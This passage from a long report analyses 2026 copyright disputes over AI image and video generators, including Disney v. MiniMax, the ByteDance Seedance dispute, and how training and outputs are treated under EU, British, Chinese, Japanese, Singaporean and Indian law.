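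If the YouTube users win, developers may have to pay for video or get it some other way. But the users could win without showing that anyone watched Runway's output instead of their videos, so a victory wouldn't be evidence that the two compete.

### The artists' case

*Andersen v. Stability AI* is older than the studios' suits and has moved slowly. The cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists sued several image companies in January 2023. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of their claims that October but let them refile. In August 2024 he allowed copyright claims to proceed against Stability AI, Midjourney, Runway and the art site DeviantArt, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Stability midjourney artist lawsuit copyright trademark claims approved*, a repost of a Verge article. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026) still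 listed the case among 113 suits in May 2026.

One of the claims that survived in 2024 is that Stability induced its users to infringe. *Cox* doesn't rule out such a claim, but it makes proof of encouragement more important. The artists could also have a stronger argument about competition than Disney does, because a client who wants an illustration in a particular artist's style can generate one instead of hiring the artist. Copyright doesn't protect style, though, so the artists would still need to connect that loss to the copying of their pictures.

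A newer suit by Evox Productions, a commercial car photography company, may be a better test of whether generators replace existing work. According to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*, Evox says that Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt used at least 100,000 of its pictures for training. A customer who needs a generic picture of a silver saloon could easily use a generator instead, but one who needs an accurate picture of next year's model is less likely to. Evox's sales records might therefore show which part of its business AI has affected.

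### How often do generators reproduce studio characters?

In October 2026 VN.ai, a start-up that checks generative AI for copyright infringement, published a test of 15 models. All of them produced a protected character at least once without the user naming it, according to Фильм Про's *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*, a Russian summary that cites the Hollywood trade publication Deadline. Midjourney 8.1 reproduced the studios' characters most often. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 also reproduced them, but its results improved noticeably after the studios sent legal demands, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem.

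VN.ai has a commercial interest in these results, because companies worried about infringement are potential customers. Фильм Про's summary doesn't include how many prompts VN.ai used or how it decided that a picture matched a character. "At least once" means little without the number of prompts, because a model that copies a character in 0.5% of attempts has a 99% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 attempts.

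A "brand safety" violation occurs when a model puts a known character in an unsuitable scene, such as one involving violence or drugs. Midjourney reportedly had these violations on 37% of text prompts, and MiniMax H3 had them on 55% of its attempts to turn an image into a video. The figures don't measure how often ordinary requests produce a copied character. The two rates also aren't comparable, because a user who uploads a picture may already have supplied the character.

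The earlier academic tests described their methods better, but they too used prompts that researchers had chosen. Paying customers' prompts matter more for damages. Richlin wrote that the Midjourney case involves tens of millions of prompts from subscribers associated with the studios' works, and that the two sides were finalising a plan to examine a statistical sample.

That number is compatible with Midjourney's statement that most of its users' images have nothing to do with the studios. The company had counted more than a billion images by October 2025. If 30 million of a billion images showed studio characters, they would be 3% of the total but still 30 million potential infringements. The real share could be quite different, because a prompt can produce several images and not every prompt that names a character produces a recognisable one. The sample should give a much better estimate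 than any test so far.

### Why a copied character is weak evidence of lost film revenue

To prove that a picture of Yoda infringes, Disney has to show that it owns the character and that the picture copies his protected features. Comparing the picture side by side with Disney's own image of Yoda may be enough to prove the copying. Disney doesn't have to show that the user would have paid for anything. Midjourney could still argue fair use.

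To prove lost revenue, Disney would have to show what users would otherwise have bought. Hardly anyone will skip a *Star Wars* film because they have a picture of Yoda, and some people may become more interested in seeing it. Losses in merchandise and licensing are more plausible. The studios argue in their complaint that Midjourney undercuts companies that pay to use the characters. The complaint gives no figure for lost sales, and the studios had no estimate of damages in October 2025.

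Suppose users generate 30 million character pictures, and one in a thousand replaces the purchase of a $20 official poster. Retailers lose $600,000 in sales, and a studio that receives a 10% royalty loses $60,000. If one in twenty replaces a purchase, the studio loses $3 million. Even the higher figure is small for a company like Disney, and neither estimate counts any loss of cinema ticket sales.

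The studios could lose more if generated videos replaced their official shorts or advertising deals. A business that would have licensed Spider-Man for a campaign might have paid more than thousands of poster buyers combined.

Unsuitable pictures might also damage a character's value, for instance if a toy company stopped licensing Shrek because the internet was full of pictures of him taking drugs. But a parody can be fair use even if it makes people think less of a character, so some of the pictures that VN.ai classes as unsafe for brands may be among the easiest to defend.

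Tests that count copied characters also leave out generic outputs, which are more likely to take work from professionals. Midjourney could block every character the studios own and still compete with illustrators and photographers as much as it does now.

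## Can American rights holders enforce copyright against developers abroad?

American copyright owners can sue a foreign developer that does business in the United States, and three studios have got past the first stage of a case against the Chinese company MiniMax. The studios would find it much harder to learn what MiniMax copied in training, or to collect damages in China. They have had quicker results with ByteDance, which added safeguards to its Seedance video generator without a court ruling, probably because it has a large American business to protect.

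### The case against MiniMax

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued in September 2025 over Hailuo AI, a service that makes images and short videos from text prompts. The defendants, Shanghai Xiyu Jizhi Technology (SXJT) of Shanghai and Nanonoble of Singapore, both do business as MiniMax.

MiniMax marketed Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket", according to *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax*, a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb. The studios say MiniMax advertised on WeChat, TikTok and Instagram with generated pictures and videos of their superheroes, and paid Instagram users to promote the service with the studios' characters. They sent MiniMax a letter documenting the infringements, but it kept the service running. The slogan doesn't show that anyone watched a Hailuo clip instead of a film, but it could hurt MiniMax if the company claims fair use, because Ross Intelligence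 lost its appeal partly for aspiring to compete directly with Westlaw.

In April 2026, the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. SXJT argued that an American court had no power over it, while Nanonoble argued that characters aren't protected just because they appear in registered films, according to MLex's *MiniMax, Nanonoble move to dismiss studios' US copyright case* (2026). The defendants also argued that the studios' claims about training and outputs were inadequate.

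Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr., of the federal court in Los Angeles, rejected all of these arguments on 22 May. He found dozens of the characters in the complaint distinctive enough for copyright. He also found it plausible that Hailuo readily copies them, based on samples the studios' lawyers had generated, and his order reproduces one showing R2-D2 and C-3PO, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss*.

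The claim for contributory liability survived because of the advertising. Paying people to show off copied superheroes is good evidence of the intent that *Cox v. Sony* requires. It is stronger evidence than Midjourney's public gallery, which displays pictures that users chose to make.

At this early stage, Blumenfeld didn't decide whether MiniMax trained on the studios' films, whether any such training was fair use, or how much MiniMax might owe. No ruling on those questions appears to have followed by early December.

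### Can an American court hear the case?

A court needs personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the particular defendant. A foreign developer doesn't need an American office to be sued in the United States, but it must have dealt with the country in some way connected to the dispute. Courts usually look at a defendant's links to one state. If no state's courts could hear the case, a federal rule, Rule 4(k)(2), lets a court count a foreign company's links to the whole country. Without that rule, a company with a few customers in each state might not be subject to suit anywhere in the country.

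Blumenfeld relied on SXJT's application to register "MINIMAX" as an American trademark. This was awkward for the defence, which had argued that MiniMax is only a brand name, not a legal entity, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Disney v MiniMax Motions Dismiss 2026*.

A trademark application is a slightly odd basis for a copyright suit because filing one doesn't involve copying a film, but it does suggest that SXJT planned to do business in the United States under that name. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes an appeals court decision, *Jekyll Island*, which allowed jurisdiction over a foreign company that held American trademark registrations, even though they hadn't strictly caused the dispute. But that company had also relied on American sales and used American procedures to enforce its rights, and the case was about trademarks. MiniMax therefore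 has a reasonable argument for a later appeal. The studios would be safer if they could also prove that Americans paid for Hailuo and that its advertisements targeted them.

A website that Americans can open is often not enough to give a US court jurisdiction over a foreign developer. In 2018 the retailer Alibaba sued the makers of a cryptocurrency called Alibabacoin in New York. The judge refused to order the makers to stop using the name because Alibaba hadn't shown it was likely that New Yorkers had bought anything through the makers' websites, according to Baker McKenzie's *U.S. Court Denies Injunction Request Against Alibaba Cryptocurrency Creator* (2018). Alibaba could try again with better evidence.

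American courts would probably lack jurisdiction over a foreign video developer that blocked American users, refused American payment cards and never advertised in the United States. Its customers elsewhere could still post videos made with its generator on YouTube, where Americans would watch them.

### Delivering the lawsuit

The studios must also formally deliver the lawsuit, a step called service. Under an international treaty, American plaintiffs normally send the papers to China's justice ministry, which passes them to the defendant. This can take many months. Judges sometimes allow email instead, but they disagree about whether the treaty permits that for defendants in China.

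Serving legal papers on a foreign developer mostly causes delay. It stops being an obstacle once the company appears in court to defend itself, as SXJT and Nanonoble did, and a developer with an American subsidiary is easier to serve. If a developer receives the papers and ignores them, the court can enter a default judgment against it. The studios would then have a judgment but no cooperation from the developer, which would make the later obstacles harder to overcome.

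### Where did the copying happen?

American copyright law applies only to acts in the United States, a principle called territoriality. This limit matters less for outputs than for training, because a foreign service can deliver outputs to customers in the United States, as when a Chicago noodle shop uses a service in Shanghai to generate an advertisement with Spider-Man. An American appeals court held in 2018 that a Polish broadcaster infringed American copyright by streaming shows from Poland to viewers in the United States. A studio could make a similar argument about generated clips.

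Training is different because a developer can download the films, cut them into clips and train the model entirely in China. American law probably doesn't cover any of those copies. The studios could look for a step that took place in the United States, such as storing the films in a rented American data centre. They could also argue that the finished model contains copies of their films, so anyone who distributes it to Americans distributes those copies. This argument would be most useful against open-weight models, which people download, and much less useful against a service whose model stays in Shanghai. Getty Images had a similar problem in Britain, where it dropped its claim about Stability AI's training for lack of evidence that the training happened there.

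Territoriality therefore leaves many of the people who lose work without an American claim. Courts consider market dilution and lost licence fees when a developer claims that its training copies were fair use. A developer that made all those copies abroad doesn't need that defence, so an American court never has to consider dilution. Suppose a Los Angeles microdrama company loses half its audience to series made with a generator trained in Shanghai. Even Judge Chhabria's theory of dilution wouldn't help the company unless it could find copying in the United States. The owner of Spider-Man could still sue over clips in which the character is recognisable.

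An American developer could use the same gap by training abroad, because the gap depends on where the copying happens, not where the company is from. However, a Chinese company is more likely to have its engineers and computers in China already.

### Getting evidence and collecting money

The studios can produce much of the evidence about Hailuo's outputs by typing prompts. The training records are harder to get because Chinese law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to a foreign court without official approval. An American judge can order a defendant to produce the data anyway and can punish a refusal, for instance by telling the jury to assume that the missing records would have hurt the company's case.

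That assumption could establish that MiniMax copied the films, but not how much the films improved its model. Without the kind of access to training data they won in the Midjourney case, the studios would struggle to show that Hailuo competes better because of their films.

If the studios won damages, they might struggle to collect them. The United States and China have no treaty that requires Chinese courts to enforce American judgments. Singapore's courts will generally enforce a foreign judgment for a fixed sum if it is final and isn't a penalty, which makes Nanonoble a useful defendant if it has the money to pay. The studios could also seek the defendants' assets in the United States, such as payments an app store owes them.

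An order to stop serving Americans might be worth more to rights holders than the damages. Companies that know about such an order generally can't legally help a defendant disobey it, so app stores and payment processors would have a strong reason to cut Hailuo off. MiniMax could still sell the service outside the United States.

### How the Seedance dispute unfolded

ByteDance faced similar complaints about Seedance 2.0 but had much more to lose, because it sells its AI tools through apps already popular in the United States, including the CapCut video editor.

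| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 February | ByteDance releases Seedance 2.0 |
| 13 February | Disney demands that it stop copying Disney characters |
| 15 February | ByteDance promises stronger safeguards |
| 20 February | The studios' trade association sends its own letter |
| Mid-March | ByteDance misses its planned worldwide launch |
| Late March | CapCut releases the model in parts of Asia, Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and Europe |
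| 31 March | Release in Japan |
| 7 April | Release in the United States |
| 31 July | ByteDance releases Seedance 2.5 |
| 17 August | ByteDance and the trade association sign an agreement |

Disney accused ByteDance of supplying Seedance with a "pirated library" of its characters, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 is so good at copying Disney characters*. Paramount Skydance, Warner Bros. Discovery, Netflix and Sony also sent letters. Their trade association, the Motion Picture Association (MPA), then sent its own, its first to a major AI company. The MPA called ByteDance's promises "general statements" and demanded a written list of specific steps by 27 February, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0*. Japan opened an investigation over anime characters.

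The two sides disagreed about who was infringing. In a statement carried by SHOOTonline, ByteDance said it was working to prevent unauthorised use of characters and likenesses "by users". According to The Decoder's *Hollywood's MPA calls Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 a machine built for "systemic infringement"* (2026), the MPA replied that the problem was built into the product, because ByteDance had trained it on studio films without permission and released it without safeguards. Midjourney and the studios have the same disagreement in court.

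ByteDance planned to launch an app outside China and sell access to businesses in mid-March, according to eMarketer's *ByteDance delays Seedance 2.0’s global rollout amid Hollywood IP pushback*. It delayed both while it worked on the legal problems. Its cloud division later opened Seedance 2.0 to business customers in more than 100 countries, but not the United States, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance rolls out Seedance 2.0 to 100+ countries*.

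CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026) gives the dates of the consumer release and describes the new safeguards. At first, users couldn't make videos from pictures or footage containing real faces. ByteDance also added software to block copyrighted characters and an invisible watermark to identify clips posted elsewhere.

American consumers got the model 54 days after its first release, about three weeks later than ByteDance had planned. Even this short delay may have mattered to ByteDance, because interest in a new video generator fades quickly when competitors release new ones every few weeks.

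The August agreement covers Seedance and ByteDance's image generator, Seedream, on services including CapCut, Dreamina and TikTok. *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* (Knapp, 2026) reports that neither side disclosed the details. *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (PetaPixel, 2026) quotes statements from the MPA's chairman, Charles Rivkin, and ByteDance's general counsel, John Rogovin. The statements cover safeguards and continued cooperation, but not payment for films used in training or removal of those films from the training data.

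### How much did the pressure achieve?

The pressure seems to have made Seedance copy fewer famous characters. In August the Hollywood trade publication Deadline reported research finding that version 2.5 was blocking attempts to use studio characters, according to WorldPing's *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes*. VN.ai's October test still found some copying. Both findings could be right if the filter catches most attempts but not all.

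A filter can also block too much. Heise online's *Copyright trouble* reports that when ByteDance first added filters in China, paying customers complained that the filters were rejecting prompts unrelated to copyrighted material. Suppose users enter a million prompts, of which 30,000 would produce a studio's character. A filter that stops 95% of those lets 1,500 through. If it also wrongly rejects 2% of the other prompts, it blocks 19,400 legitimate requests. A good test of Seedance would report both kinds of error, because a developer can always reduce one by accepting more of the other.

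The studios' complaints are the most likely cause of the safeguards ByteDance added in the spring, given the timing and ByteDance's own statements. ByteDance may also have had other reasons to improve its filters. It wants professional customers, who don't want characters like Spider-Man to appear unexpectedly in their advertisements. In October it gave 20 studios and directors trial access to a higher-resolution version of Seedance 2.5, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Gives 20 Global Studios and Directors Access to Seedance 2.5 4K*.

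MiniMax also received a letter from the studios but carried on. Unlike MiniMax, ByteDance had popular American apps at risk, which may explain why the two responded differently, though two companies are too few to show this. If the apps do explain it, letters will work better on large developers that need the American market than on small ones that can do without it.

The safeguards do little for stock libraries and effects artists, who mostly compete with clips that have no famous characters. Seedance is also becoming more useful for their work, and ByteDance Seed promotes version 2.5's green-screen and camera-angle tools for film and advertising.

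### Do foreign developers have an unfair advantage?

The argument that foreign developers escape American copyright law is strongest for training. Anthropic's library of pirated books led to an expensive settlement. If a Chinese developer kept a similar library of films on servers in Hangzhou, American law would probably not apply to those copies. American developers also have to hand over internal records when they are sued, which is expensive and can be embarrassing. A foreign developer can release a model at home, let users attract attention to it by generating famous characters, and add safeguards before selling it to Americans.

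But American developers have done much the same. Midjourney and Meta, for example, also trained on unlicensed work. Warner Bros. complained that ByteDance, like other AI companies, used copyrighted characters for publicity and added safeguards once lawyers got involved. The Decoder points out that OpenAI had done this more than once. TheWrap's *ByteDance Is Hollywood’s Latest AI Boogeyman* compares the reaction to Seedance with the one to OpenAI's Sora 2 a few months earlier.

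A foreign developer that sells to Americans also faces the same law on outputs as an American one. The three studios are making similar claims against MiniMax and Midjourney, and neither company has had to pay yet. Foreign developers can face additional difficulties. ByteDance kept Seedance 2.0 out of the United States for weeks, while Disney had already signed an exclusive deal with OpenAI.

By December, the median video from Seedance 2.5, a leading Chinese model, cost more than three times as much as one from Google in Arena's comparison, although Axios had written in February that Chinese AI models tend to be cheaper and faster. If avoiding American copyright law saved Chinese developers a lot of money, we might expect their video generators to be cheaper. Prices also depend on computing costs, clip length and how much profit a company wants, so the legal advantage may still be worth something,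 but the comparison suggests that other costs matter more.

Access to video may also matter more. ByteDance and Kuaishou run huge video apps, and Google owns YouTube. Each may have rights to use some of what its users upload, depending on its terms and on whether the uploader owned the video. A start-up in either country has no such collection. The ability to copy Hollywood films in China might be very valuable to a small developer and worth much less to ByteDance, but nobody outside these companies has the tests needed to tell.

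Foreign developers therefore seem to have a limited advantage. It comes mainly from training models beyond the reach of American courts, and it shrinks when a developer wants American customers. Nobody has measured how much better or cheaper it makes their models.

### Trade, app stores and legislation

The United States appears to have no trade restriction or statute in force that specifically targets foreign video generators over copyright. The most direct political demand came on 17 March, when Senators Peter Welch and Marsha Blackburn wrote to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo. They told him to shut down Seedance 2.0 immediately and remove unlicensed material from the company's data, according to the Office of Senator Peter Welch's *Welch, Blackburn, Urge ByteDance to Immediately Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’* (2026). The letter had no legal force, and ByteDance released the model in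 the United States three weeks later.

The senators cited a user who claimed that Seedance had copied the most expensive shot in the film *F1* for nine cents. That figure is for imitating a shot that someone else had already designed, staged and filmed, so we can't infer from it what a director would spend to get an equally good new shot out of Seedance.

Welch and Blackburn have also proposed the TRAIN Act, which would help copyright owners find out whether developers had used their work for training. The bill would cover American companies as well as foreign ones, but it would be easier to use against Midjourney than against a developer whose records are all in China.

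Existing trade law is poorly suited to blocking AI-generated videos from abroad. The US International Trade Commission can keep infringing goods out of the country, but an appeals court decided in 2015 that this power doesn't extend to digital files sent over the internet. Some members of Congress have proposed letting judges order internet providers to block foreign piracy sites. Those proposals target sites that exist mainly to infringe, and an AI service that also makes advertisements and birthday cards could argue that it isn't one.

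App stores could do more to block foreign video generators. In January 2025 a law about ByteDance's ownership of TikTok led Apple and Google to remove TikTok and CapCut from their American stores for several weeks. Congress passed that law over national security, not copyright, but removal would also work against a video generator that depends on a phone app. It would be less effective against one that people use through a website, and would barely affect an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

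## How do other countries' copyright laws treat training and outputs?

Japan and Singapore generally let companies train AI on copyrighted work without permission, even for profit. The European Union does too, unless the owner objects. Britain has no exception for commercial training, and Chinese law doesn't settle the matter. The laws differ less on outputs. In most of these places, a company risks liability if its customers generate a recognisable character.

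The table compares the rules. India's row describes a government proposal, not current law.

| | May a company train without permission? | Can owners opt out? | Who answers for infringing outputs? | Do the rules reach models trained abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Usually | Yes | Often the provider | Partly, through the AI Act |
| Britain | Not for commercial use | No opt-out needed | Unsettled | Not so far, but an appeal could change this |
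| China | Unsettled | No formal system | The service, if it did too little to prevent them | Yes, if the public in China can use them |
| Japan | Usually | No general right | The user, and sometimes the provider | Mainly through outputs |
| Singapore | Yes, with lawful access | No, not even by contract | Ordinary infringement rules apply | Mainly through outputs |
| India (proposal) | Yes, for a fee | No | Ordinary infringement rules apply | Probably, through the fee |

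The last column matters a great deal to local artists and film-makers because even if a country requires a licence for every training copy made on its territory, its illustrators can still lose work to a generator trained abroad.

### The European opt-out

A 2019 EU directive lets anyone copy "lawfully accessible works" for text and data mining, which means using software to find patterns and other information in digital material. Copyright owners can opt out, but for work published online they must do so in a machine-readable form. The directive predates useful image generators, so lawyers have argued ever since about whether it covers training them.

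Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General (a legal adviser to the EU's Court of Justice), thinks it usually covers AI training. He gave his view on 3 November 2026 in *Like Company v. Google*, the first generative AI case to reach the court. A Hungarian publisher had sued over the use of its news articles by Gemini, Google's chatbot. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) treated the questions about training as hypothetical because nothing showed that Gemini had learned from those articles. He answered them anyway, but warned that some of his views were provisional.

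The judges don't have to follow him, and they had only just begun deliberating. He analyzed language models, but the exception applies to films and pictures as well as text, so much of his reasoning should also apply to video generators.

Szpunar would attach two conditions, according to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026). First, developers could not take material from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or get around technical protection. Second, they would have to respect opt-outs. A website can opt out with robots.txt, a file that specifies what automated visitors may collect. Szpunar would also accept a sentence in the site's terms of use if current software can reliably interpret it.

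These conditions protect films better than they protect pictures. Subscription services encrypt most films, so a developer that broke the encryption to copy them would lose the exception. Trailers, free clips and photographs aren't encrypted, so they depend on the opt-out. But an opt-out in a robots.txt file covers only the site it is on. A photographer who sells a picture to a hundred magazines would need all of them to opt out, and a studio can't add the file to a fan's website. An opt-out also doesn't affect a model already trained on the work.

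The EU's AI Act also requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs, and to publish a summary of their training content, as the law firm Hannes Snellman explains. Under the European Commission's guidelines, these rules can cover image and video generators trained with more than 10²³ calculations, a threshold the leading video generators very likely pass.

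Under the Act's preamble, the copyright duty applies wherever the training took place. A Chinese company that trained a video generator in Shanghai would therefore need a policy for respecting European opt-outs before selling it in Paris. This fills part of the gap that American law leaves, but it doesn't make the copying in Shanghai an infringement or entitle a French studio to damages. The Commission enforces this duty and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

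The required summary is also fairly general. Developers must name their main datasets and the websites they took the most material from, but they don't have to list individual works. A studio might learn that a developer had collected millions of clips from a video site without learning whether any of its own films were among them.

### Who is responsible for a chatbot's answer?

Szpunar advised the court to focus on what Gemini tells its users. Like Company relies on a special EU right for press publishers, not on copyright (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). Szpunar thinks an answer can infringe that right if it recognisably reuses so much of an article's wording that readers no longer need the original. Merely repeating the facts is allowed.

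This nearly makes direct substitution part of the definition of infringement. Like Company's example probably fails the test. Its site had reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, and Gemini's summary mentioned a special 25-metre pool that wasn't in the article. The summary didn't copy the article's expression, though readers might still have skipped the article after reading the inaccurate summary.

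According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Advocate General Szpunar would hold the provider responsible if such uses are inherent to its business model or if it hasn't taken suitable and effective measures against them. A court that applied the same idea to video would be unlikely to accept Midjourney's argument that its users make the pictures, and would ask how well the company's filters work.

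### Does a trained model contain copies?

In November 2025, a British judge rejected a claim that a trained AI model contained copies of its training material. A week later, a court in Munich accepted a similar claim.

In the Munich case, GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, showed that ChatGPT would reproduce large parts of the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple prompts. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), OpenAI argued that its models learn patterns from all their training data and don't store particular texts, and that users are responsible for what they ask for.

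The court rejected both arguments. It found that the models had memorised the lyrics, partly because the probability of each next piece of text was often close to 100%, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law* reports that the court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs.

The Munich court read the mining exception more narrowly than Szpunar later did. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, reports that the court applied the exception to copies made while preparing the training data but not to training the model itself. The two readings are partly compatible if the exception covers learning general patterns but not memorising a particular song. If the Court of Justice adopts Szpunar's broader reading, German courts will have to follow it.

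In an earlier German case, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the group that compiled the web image collection used to train many image generators, for downloading one of his photographs. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in 2024, and an appeals court agreed in December 2025. These rulings concerned preparing a dataset, so they don't contradict the Munich ruling about what a trained model contains.

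The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, and an appeal is pending, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*. Moving the model to another country would resolve the storage problem, but ChatGPT would still have to stop giving the lyrics to German users. OpenAI must also disclose how much revenue the reproductions generated and compensate GEMA for its losses, as IRIS Merlin, a European legal database, reports. GEMA could establish infringement without proving that anyone had stopped paying for the songs, although whether anyone did affects how much money it gets.

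In the British case, Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. By the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in Britain, and it dropped its claims about training and outputs, as Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* explains.

Getty still argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into Britain. According to Wilkins (2025), in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible thing like a model can be an "article" under this part of the law. But she held that Stable Diffusion wasn't an infringing copy because it didn't store Getty's pictures. The law firm CMS reports that Getty won only a limited trade mark claim over old outputs that included its watermarks.

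The British and Munich rulings conflict less than they seem. GEMA had evidence that the model reproduced lyrics almost word for word. Getty argued that a model can be an "infringing copy" even if it doesn't contain an actual copy, according to Tobitt (2025) in the trade publication Press Gazette. A studio that could use a simple prompt to reproduce a film's shots almost frame by frame would therefore have a better case in either country than one whose films were only used to train the generator on how thrillers look.

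Smith let Getty appeal, saying the question had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". Even if Getty wins, the ruling might have little effect. People in Britain can download one version of Stability's model or use another, which runs on servers abroad, through a website. Only the downloadable version enters the country, so Taylor Wessing (2026) expects the web version to escape liability. Most commercial video generators work like the web version.

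### Britain still has no plan for training

British law permits text and data analysis for non-commercial research, which doesn't help a company that sells a video generator. In December 2024 the government proposed a broader exception with an opt-out, much like the EU's. Musicians, publishers and film-makers objected strongly, and most responses to the government's consultation opposed it.

In March 2026 the government published a report and an economic assessment, as Parliament had required, and said it no longer had a preferred option. The assessment was cautious about adding up the gains and losses because it had little reliable evidence on how much AI investment a new exception would bring or how much income creators would lose.

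A company that trains a commercial generator in Britain without licences therefore takes a serious legal risk. It can avoid that risk by training abroad, and after the Getty ruling it can sell the result in Britain. So for now, the law affects where developers train more than it affects what British illustrators compete with. A Getty victory on appeal would change this for downloadable models.

### China has been stricter about outputs than training

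China's copyright statute has no exception for data mining. It lists permitted uses, such as private study and quotation, but none clearly covers a company training a commercial model. Government rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to use data from lawful sources and not to infringe intellectual property rights, but they don't specify whether training on copyrighted works without a license infringes.

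China's rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China, wherever the provider is based, and the authorities can have foreign services blocked for breaking them. The rules don't apply to a company that only develops a model in China without offering it to the public there, but copyright law still does.

The best-known Chinese cases concern Ultraman, a giant superhero from a Japanese television series. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a website that let paying members generate pictures of him. It ordered the company to prevent such outputs, including by filtering prompts, and awarded 10,000 yuan, or about $1,400. The owner's Chinese licensee had also asked for Ultraman to be removed from the training data. The court refused because another company had trained the model the website used, so the ruling doesn't settle whether training infringes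 copyright.

A second case, in Hangzhou, involved a platform where users could upload a few pictures to train a small add-on that made an image generator good at drawing one character. One user made an Ultraman add-on and shared it. The court held the platform liable for contributing to the infringement because it made money from the service and should have noticed the problem, since Ultraman is famous and pictures of him were on display. It awarded 30,000 yuan (about $4,100), and an appeals court upheld the decision in December 2024.

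This is easier for a copyright owner to prove than contributory liability in the United States, where the Supreme Court now requires intent. Disney might therefore find it easier to hold a platform responsible for its users' images in Hangzhou than in Los Angeles. It would have much less reason to sue if the award were a few thousand dollars, although an order to block the character could be worth far more.

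The Hangzhou courts were more lenient about training, suggesting that it could be permissible if it isn't meant to reproduce a work's original expression and doesn't interfere with the work's normal use or unreasonably harm its owner. These remarks don't bind other Chinese courts the way an American appeals court's rulings bind trial judges, and the case wasn't about a company training a large model on films.

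American studios could still ask a Chinese court to decide that question. China protects foreign works under international treaties, and its copyright law covers copies made in Shanghai, which American law probably doesn't reach. The studios would have difficulty getting evidence, because Chinese courts don't give plaintiffs the broad access to an opponent's records that the studios have won in the Midjourney case.

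### Japan's exception and the Sora 2 dispute

Since 2019, Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act has allowed people to use a work without permission if their purpose isn't to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it. Unlike watching a film, running software over ten thousand films to measure how water moves doesn't count as enjoyment. The exception covers commercial data analysis, and copyright owners have no general right to opt out.

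Japan's exception has two main limits. One is that it doesn't cover copying done even partly for the purpose of enjoying a work's expression. In March 2024 a panel of Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs concluded that a developer has this purpose, even if it also has an analytical one, when it trains a model to reproduce the creative expression in particular works. So someone who trains a generator on one animator's drawings to reproduce her characters probably can't use the exception.

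The other limit is that the exception doesn't apply if the use would unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests, considering the type of work and how it is used. The panel's standard example is a database sold for data analysis. A developer that copies it without paying takes what the owner is selling. An archive that sold labelled footage to AI developers could make a similar argument, but the owner of an ordinary film would find it harder.

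OpenAI's release of Sora 2 in September 2025 strained Japanese tolerance of AI but was less of a test of this exception. OpenAI initially allowed characters unless their owners objected, and users posted many clips of characters from Pokémon and other Japanese series. A Japanese minister publicly asked the company not to infringe copyright, and an anti-piracy association whose members include Studio Ghibli demanded that OpenAI stop using its members' work for training without permission. The association argued that Japanese law generally requires permission in advance, and that an owner's failure to object doesn't excuse infringement.

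That is a good argument about the clips, because Article 30-4 doesn't let anyone publish a recognisable Pikachu for others to enjoy, but a weaker one about training in general. The association tried to connect the two by suggesting that training a model that produces such close copies may have involved making infringing copies. But if OpenAI made those training copies in the United States, Japanese law probably doesn't apply to them, whichever reading of Article 30-4 is right.

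Within days of the launch, OpenAI promised character owners more control. Public pressure led to safeguards without a court ruling, as it did with ByteDance's Seedance a few months later.

### Singapore and India

Singapore's 2021 Copyright Act has one of the broadest exceptions. It permits copying for computational data analysis, including for profit, if the developer has lawful access to the work. Owners can't remove this permission by contract. For example, a stock footage library in Singapore can't rely on a subscription clause banning AI training, although it can charge more for the subscription. Developers can't bypass a paywall, and they risk losing the exception if they use a source they know to be pirated.

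In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed letting developers train on any work they had lawfully accessed. Owners couldn't refuse, but developers would have to pay a share of their revenue to a central body, which would distribute it to owners whether or not they had lost sales because of AI. Basing the fee on worldwide revenue would make it harder to avoid by training outside India, although India would still have to collect it from companies with few assets in the country.

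### Where competition counts as harm

International copyright treaties set a three-step test for the exceptions that countries may create. An exception must cover a special case, must not conflict with the work's normal exploitation, and must not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests. The last two steps concern the market for the work, much as the fourth factor does in American fair use. The EU directive and the Chinese statute both include versions of the test, and the harm limit in Japan's Article 30-4 resembles the last step.

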